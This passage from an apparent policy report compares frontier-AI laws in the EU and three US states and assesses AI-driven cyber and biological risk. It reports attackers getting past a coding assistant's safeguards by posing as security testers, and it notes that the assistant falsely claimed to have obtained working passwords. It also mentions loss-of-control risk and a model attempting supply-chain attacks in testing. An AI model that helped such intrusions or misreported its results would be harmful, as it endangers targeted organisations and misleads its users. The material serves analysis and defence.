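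The power to withdraw a model resembles what the US Commerce Department did to Fable 5 in June. But the AI Act, a law written for AI models, sets out the power and its grounds in advance, and a developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also starts on 1 January 2027, though its most demanding duties don't apply until 2028.

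The laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The laws cover any company whose models people in these states can use, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the company does not have to be based there. In practice, the laws cover every major frontier developer in the world.

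#### What developers must do

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) identifies four main duties for developers: publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois impose nearly the same duties. Only large frontier developers need a framework, while smaller ones publish a basic report on each model and report incidents.

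The framework resembles the one in the EU's code. The developer describes which capabilities it considers dangerous, what it will do when a model has them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model from theft. It must then follow its own rules. As in the EU, the developer decides how strict those rules are, but these laws don't allow any state official to order it to withdraw a model.

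The laws in California, New York and Illinois differ mainly on incident reporting and registration. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours in all three states if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must renew their registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, while California doesn't require registration.

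#### What counts as catastrophic?

The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

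- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These laws are compulsory, but they cover only a few risks, roughly the ones CAISI tests for plus loss of control. They do not cover discrimination, political manipulation, fraud against individuals or invasions of privacy.

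The state laws cover less of the cyber problem than Executive Order 14409 does when a person directs the attack and the harm falls below the laws' thresholds. Suppose a criminal uses Heron to break into a hospital's computers, directing it at each step, and three patients die. Because a person was in charge, fewer than 51 people were hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, this is neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident on a plain reading of the Illinois definitions, so Alder would not have to report it. Under the EU's code, Alder would have to report a serious breach within five days and the deaths within ten. The executive order does not require incident reports, but the NSA's benchmark is meant to identify models that could help such a criminal.

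The definition also contains a rough test of uplift. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's defence of Fable in June, that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, would not fit this exclusion. Without such a rule, every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to somebody else's, but the rule also means that the law can count a risk where a model provides no uplift. The EU's code takes more account of other models, and exempts a model from its security measures if an open-weight model is already more capable.

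#### How the states arrived at nearly the same law

SB 53's sponsors weakened the bill to meet objections. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

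New York also moved towards the California model. Lawmakers repealed the text they had passed in 2025 and replaced it with a new article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version closely follows SB 53 and exempts academic research. Latham & Watkins judges the three states' laws on frontier models similar enough that a company which complies in California needs only modest changes for Illinois until the audits begin. If that is right, the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules is weaker for frontier models.

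#### Enforcement and audits

The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These state fines are small for a large developer. If Alder had annual revenue of €10 billion, a $3 million fine would be roughly 0.03% of its revenue, while the EU could fine it up to €300 million, or 3%. Several violations could cost more, and a public case would also embarrass the company.

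Officials also have to find out about violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025) objected that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but relying on these sources is still a weak way to detect a risk assessment that is merely careless.

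New York and Illinois partly answer this objection. New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois requires an outside audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in the United States. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

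These audits test whether a company has followed the law and its own framework but don't directly test whether its model is dangerous, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage because accounting firms may lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits.

California lawmakers have proposed rules for the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries that their models caused. This defence would give companies a reason to seek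 an inspection, whereas Illinois requires one, but a certifier's mistake could leave an injured person without compensation.

### Federal proposals to override or replace state law

Congress can override (or "pre-empt") these state laws, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to prepare a proposal for a single national framework. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026 and asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that the administration considers unduly burdensome.

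Congress had not settled on a replacement by July 2026. At that time, the Congressional Research Service listed a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. It also listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a House bill that would require testing of certain AI models before deployment but, as its name suggests, focuses on civil rights harms.

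The argument for one national law is strongest for rules on everyday uses, because a company might otherwise have to adapt the same hiring software for dozens of states. It is weaker for frontier models as long as the state laws are this similar. What would replace those laws matters most. If Congress pre-empted all three and left only Executive Order 14409, developers would no longer have a legal duty to report catastrophic incidents and would only be invited to volunteer for a cyber test.

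A developer can meet Illinois's requirements by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has recognised as equivalent. In the Senate's version, the federal standard must address the same catastrophic risks and include incident reporting and independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify because it requires neither reporting nor audits. A later federal framework could qualify, and companies would then have one set of duties without Congress having to override the Illinois law.

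### Training compute, revenue or capability?

A frontier law must specify which facts about a model or its developer determine whether its rules apply. The EU uses training compute, the states combine compute with revenue, and the American order uses a capability test.

Developers can estimate training compute with simple arithmetic. For a standard language model it is about

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

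where a parameter is one of the model's internal numerical settings and a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below half the states' threshold. If the developer spends another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶. The Illinois law counts this later training, so it would apply.

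Training compute is a useful measure because the developer knows the figure early, often before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of the chips and electricity used. The figure also stays the same if the model underperforms in a test. But compute only roughly indicates danger. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a finished model can become more capable when given more time and computing power for each question. A specialised model might also be dangerous well below either threshold.

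Fixed thresholds can also become outdated by covering too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wrote it for about five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Crowell & Moring cites a similar forecast for the states' higher threshold, with a handful of models above it in mid-2026, about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kratsios's objection to fixed thresholds therefore has some support from people who favour regulation.

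The chairs propose a different remedy, though. They want the Commission to update the threshold, let developers quickly contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk, and consider measures related to capability. The Act already allows the Commission to change the threshold without new legislation and to designate a model that falls below it. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, which the legislature would then have to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The argument that thresholds can be updated is therefore stronger for the EU's law than for California's.

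Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the full rules. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its models. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a very strong model and never have to publish a safety framework. New York's law may also be limited to models that cost more than $100 million in compute. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports this condition, but Latham & Watkins' comparison does not list it, and the condition may be left over from the text New York repealed.

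Capability is the criterion closest to what governments care about, but someone has to test a model before categorizing it this way, and a voluntary framework cannot guarantee that testing. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the order's classified benchmark with the EU's published criteria, which a company can apply to itself.

Rules can also combine compute thresholds with capability tests, as the EU's code already does. Developers must test models above a compute threshold, and the safeguards each model needs depend on the results. A threshold that is too low imposes a modest burden by requiring unnecessary tests of some harmless models, while one that is too high can let a dangerous model go untested. This favours a fairly low threshold, with quick exemptions for models that turn out to be unremarkable.

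### The regimes compared

In this table, "catastrophic harm" means the states' shared definition.

| Regime | Harms | Trigger | Main duties | Assessor | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattack | Classified test of cyber capability | None; voluntary access for up to 30 days | NSA and other agencies | None required | None |
| EU AI Act: uses | Many, including discrimination, manipulation and unsafe products | Purpose of the system | Obey bans; assess risks, keep records and allow human supervision for high-risk uses | Usually the developer; an outside body in some cases | Public register of many high-risk systems | 7% of turnover or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
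| EU AI Act: frontier models | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation and other systemic risks | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations; Commission can designate others | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Developer and, under the code, outside evaluators; Commission can test | Under the code, full report to AI Office and public summary where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
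| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Developer | Framework and model reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm | As in California | As in California, plus registration; incident reports within 72 hours | Developer | Framework and model reports; yearly state summary of incidents from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
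| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic harm | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Developer; outside auditor checks compliance | Framework, model reports and redacted audit; yearly state summary of incidents from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |

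## How serious is the cyber risk, and what reduces it?

Executive Order 14409, the EU's code of practice and the three state laws all cover cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are also the AI danger with the most evidence, from both tests and real attacks. The tests show that models became much better at hacking during 2026. The resulting damage is harder to predict because it depends on who uses the models and how well people defend their networks.

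### Attacks on simulated networks

Early tests of a model's hacking skill used one puzzle at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A real intrusion takes many such steps across several computers. Testers therefore build a mock company network, called a **cyber range**, and give the model a goal to pursue there without human help.

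UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

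In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in another quarter. But the newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That range focuses on the computers that run physical equipment, and no model had solved it before. Two later models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed The Last Ones almost routinely, The Decoder reported.

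AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is unlikely to explain 12 successes in a row, since a model with a 75% chance of success in each run would manage that only about 3% of the time.

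The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Expected loss depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance of success, and a criminal could afford many attempts at $168 each. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

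### How fast is the capability growing?

UK AISI also measures a model's **time horizon**, the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. The institute estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of short and long hacking tasks, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. If a horizon of *H* doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

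*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. Published results from METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

These estimates rest on thin data, especially for long tasks. Only six tasks in the collection would take an expert eight hours or more. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. To compare old models with new ones, it also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which understates what the new ones can do. Still, the February trend estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out.

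The larger problem is that the test has become too easy for the models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the limit. AISI could therefore tell that the model was ahead of the trend, but not by how much or whether a new, faster trend had begun. In December the institute said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, which is a weaker claim than saying it would continue.

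In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that people who had called the two models equal were partly right, because some published comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

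### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI uses levels defined in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, to decide when a model's hacking skills require stronger safeguards. A model is at the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to attacking at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

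A model reaches the **Critical** level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. A High model makes familiar attacks cheaper and more common, while a Critical model could do work that now takes a very skilled team.

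OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, shortly before it began releasing the model. OpenAI's evidence varies in strength. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. As Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out, this benchmark supplies the flaws, their patches and debugging tools, and combines results from five attempts at each flaw. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean Astra can break into any browser. Information about the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data.

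OpenAI shared the worry about training data and built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. This is better evidence for Critical than the perfect score, because the first definition is about unknown flaws. Still, two flaws in one piece of software fall far short of "many" critical systems. UK AISI's later result on Zero Energy is more relevant to the second definition, because the models were given only a goal and had to find their own way in, though the network was simulated.

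The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built from real systems. That was far more than the 34 GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but Astra still failed most of the challenges.

### What the tests leave out

In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

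Zero Energy's computers ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching them or responding. UK AISI had to switch off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A network configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Each of these weaknesses made the attack easier. But the network had none of the forgotten accounts and ageing software that make many real networks easier to attack.

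UK AISI nevertheless called its result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about capability, since better tools, a larger budget or a human adviser could improve the models' performance. But real attackers may succeed less often, because UK AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test and an ordinary criminal would have to get round them. UK AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human hacker.

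The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British agency that helps organisations defend their computers. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. But he said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift*.

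### AI in real attacks

Until recently, there was little sign that AI had changed hacking. In July 2025, about 50 experts from government, industry and research met in Washington and broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was incremental. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), one participant said criminals made plenty of money without AI and had little reason to build new tools.

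Four months later, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that relied on AI far more heavily. It said a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. The attackers got round the model's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Most public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used its model.

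This way of working had spread by autumn 2026. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program published in July as a tool for authorised security testing. ARTEX directs AI models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek through the stages of an intrusion, and has no model of its own. Attackers had used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

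One set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Another campaign went through a cloud backup service to reach its customers. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this was how many they tried to sign in to. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised accounts, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. iAfrica also describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine.

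In those two campaigns, the confirmed success rates were roughly 7% and 5%. Investigators may have missed some break-ins, and the targets were not a random sample, but the rates are still far below the 100% that Astra achieved on Zero Energy. A low success rate does not hinder attackers much when each attempt takes few resources. An attacker who succeeds once in 20 attempts and targets 200 organisations will get into about ten.

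The FBI also found that the attackers most often connected Chinese models to ARTEX, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, which is fairly cheap and had no observable safeguards when users described their work as security testing. Holding back the strongest American models would therefore probably not have stopped most of these attacks. It could still stop worse ones, since the attackers got these results without a model as capable as Astra.

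Attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These figures don't show how many of the attacks used AI. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find flaws on a large scale that organisations have long tolerated. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, his agency thinks Britain should prepare for such an attack in that time and regards China as best placed to carry one out. China has repeatedly denied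 similar accusations.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Defenders also want to find flaws, but they can fix most of them without writing an exploit. One might therefore expect defenders to benefit most from a model that is good at discovery, and attackers from a model that is good at exploitation.

This is a concern because Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploitation. The evidence of an advance in discovery was less certain, partly because earlier models were already good at finding flaws. However, writing exploits also helps defenders. A working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, so engineers don't waste time on a false alarm. Cloudflare, which protects websites, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, remarked on how few false alarms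 Mythos Preview raised.

Defenders have some other advantages. A software company has its own source code, can search it for flaws before releasing a product, and can protect millions of users with a single fix. Searching has also become cheap. In one experiment by UK AISI, it cost less than £150 for a model to find a way for an ordinary user of a computing system to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

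But an attacker needs only one route into a network, so a defender has to close every serious one. Organisations are also slow to use new tools. The experts in Washington thought paperwork, compliance rules and the cost of connecting AI to existing systems held defenders back more than the technology did. Some of them expected attackers to turn to deceiving people as software became harder to break. An attacker who uses a model to write a convincing message from someone's boss doesn't need a software flaw.

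The balance therefore probably differs between targets. A large software company with good engineers may benefit overall, while a small hospital that runs old software and employs one technician may become easier to attack. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos's capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

### Project Glasswing

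One way to help defenders is to give them a new model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing the model to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak.

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview's help. It had found 22 in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'*. The security company Palo Alto Networks said Mythos and other frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks.

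Epoch AI also counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. In April the total was about 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times that level. Much of the increase may be due to the enormous search Anthropic paid for rather than to a better model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them.

The results for curl support this explanation. Its maintainers had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so most other software probably has more flaws left to find.

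These figures count flaws, but the number of attacks that Glasswing prevented is unknown. Attackers would never have exploited some of the flaws, and a serious flaw in a popular browser matters more than a hundred minor ones. The programme's benefit also depends on whether the partners' customers installed the fixes.

### When does a few weeks' lead help?

Suppose attackers can find and exploit a flaw on the day a model becomes public. A system is then exposed for roughly

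weeks to write the fix + weeks to install it − weeks of lead,

or not at all if the answer is zero or less. In the earlier example, Alder's trusted partners got its model Heron two weeks before the public did. A browser company finds a flaw with Heron on the first day. It takes one week to write a fix, and its users' browsers install the fix automatically within another week. The exposure is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 weeks, so the lead has done its job.

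Suppose Heron finds a flaw in a hospital scanner. The manufacturer takes four weeks to write a fix, and the hospital takes another 26 to install it because it can't easily do without the scanner. With a two-week lead, the exposure is 4 + 26 − 2 = 28 weeks. Doubling the lead to four weeks would only reduce this to 26 weeks. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody will write a fix, and even a lead of several years wouldn't help unless the hospital used it to disconnect or replace the scanner.

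Safeguards can give defenders more time. If they keep attackers from misusing Heron, the attackers may have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which Haigh expects four to six months after the best closed ones. In this example, that would shorten the scanner's exposure to between about two and 11 weeks. The lead could also help defenders less than the formula implies if attackers already have another model that is as good.

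A patch can put organisations that are slow to install it at risk, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests much the same skill, turning a known flaw into a working exploit, and Astra scored 100% on it. This is one reason early access for software companies has to come with faster patching by everyone else.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mythos was in some ways easy to deal with, because companies such as Mozilla could patch their software before attackers got to it. They think those defenders may have needed only a few weeks. That seems right for companies that write and update their own software, but the organisations the NCSC worries about most, such as those running old industrial equipment, are more like the hospital. Defenders can also lose access suddenly, as they did when the June suspension cut off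 Mythos 5.

### The clearinghouse and faster patching

If many organisations search for flaws at once, they will sometimes search the same code, report the same problems, and send maintainers more reports than those maintainers can handle. Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury-led clearinghouse the job of preventing this. According to the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates the searches, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

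Checking and ranking reports may be the most useful of these jobs. Curl's maintainers had to examine five reports to find one minor flaw, and a small team that received 500 would need help deciding which to examine first. There is little public evidence so far about how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or how quickly they were fixed.

One difficulty is that the NSA helps to run the clearinghouse. The NSA defends American systems, but it also breaks into foreign ones, and unpatched flaws help it do that. The order has no rule for what should happen when the clearinghouse learns of a flaw the NSA would like to keep using. A software company might hesitate to report a flaw if it suspected that the fix would be delayed.

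Most organisations rely on others to write patches, so their own problem is installing them. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take systems off the internet if they don't need to be online, and replace or disconnect any exposed system that nobody can patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Following it would also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the money would not be wasted if models improved more slowly than expected.

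But knowing what to do has rarely been enough. A water company that improves its security pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and to other companies that an attacker could have reached through it. Participants at the Washington meeting suggested using liability, insurance and government purchasing rules to change these incentives. The executive order does little to change them. It calls for binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems, but it offers hospitals, banks and local utilities tools and services without requiring them to patch anything. It also tells officials to see whether existing grant programmes could support people developing AI tools for finding flaws.

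The British government has reported that two pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Ministers were also considering stronger rules in a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

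### Prosecution

Prosecution, which the executive order makes a priority, can work when police can arrest the attackers. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stolen about 8.2 million records. An arrest may prevent a gang's next attack and deter others, but it can't make stolen medical or financial records private again.

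Prosecution is much less effective against foreign intelligence services. Microsoft attributed the attack through the cloud backup service to a group aligned with China, whose members are unlikely to appear in court even if the United States indicts them. Acting against the makers of hacking tools is difficult too. ARTEX's author, who denied any part in the attacks, removed the program from its original site on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though they couldn't tell how many belonged to criminals.

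## How serious is the biological risk, and what reduces it?

An AI model can carry out much of a cyberattack on its own because everything the attack needs is on a computer. A biological attack also needs a laboratory. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and could fail or give up at any point.

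The biological danger from AI probably grows gradually. In cybersecurity, testers can see when a model writes a working exploit, but SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, argues in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* that biology is unlikely to have an equally clear threshold, because models help people a little more at each of many steps.

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it, so a test on novices provides little evidence about other users. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect a lone attacker to gain information and advice but still lack skill and equipment. An organised group can do more with the same information because its members can pool their skills. Someone who already works in a suitable laboratory can bypass many outside checks. A state weapons programme has the least to learn,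 but a small improvement could matter more there because it has specialists and advanced facilities.

### AI-designed viruses

Besides chatbots, scientists use **biological design tools**, AI models trained on genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. On 6 August 2026, the journal *Science* published the experiment in which researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used such tools to design viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

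This is a long way from designing a human disease. A dangerous new pathogen would have to replicate in people, spread between them and make them ill, and a new genetic sequence doesn't necessarily do any of these things. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. Legis1 reports that Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for gene editing, said in June 2026 that biology is complex and that chatbots had not yet come up with brand-new ideas.

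If design tools do become dangerous, they will be hard to control. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The developers of one tool left human-infecting viruses out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability with further training.

For now, most public evidence about uplift concerns chatbots, and most of it asks whether they help beginners with known methods.

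### Tests on paper and on screen

The worry about chatbots dates from a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens and ways to get them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well.

In a 2024 study, RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but both studies assessed only written responses, and models have improved a great deal since.

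A later study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much more uplift on computer-based biology problems. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who used mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this comparison may favor the novices.

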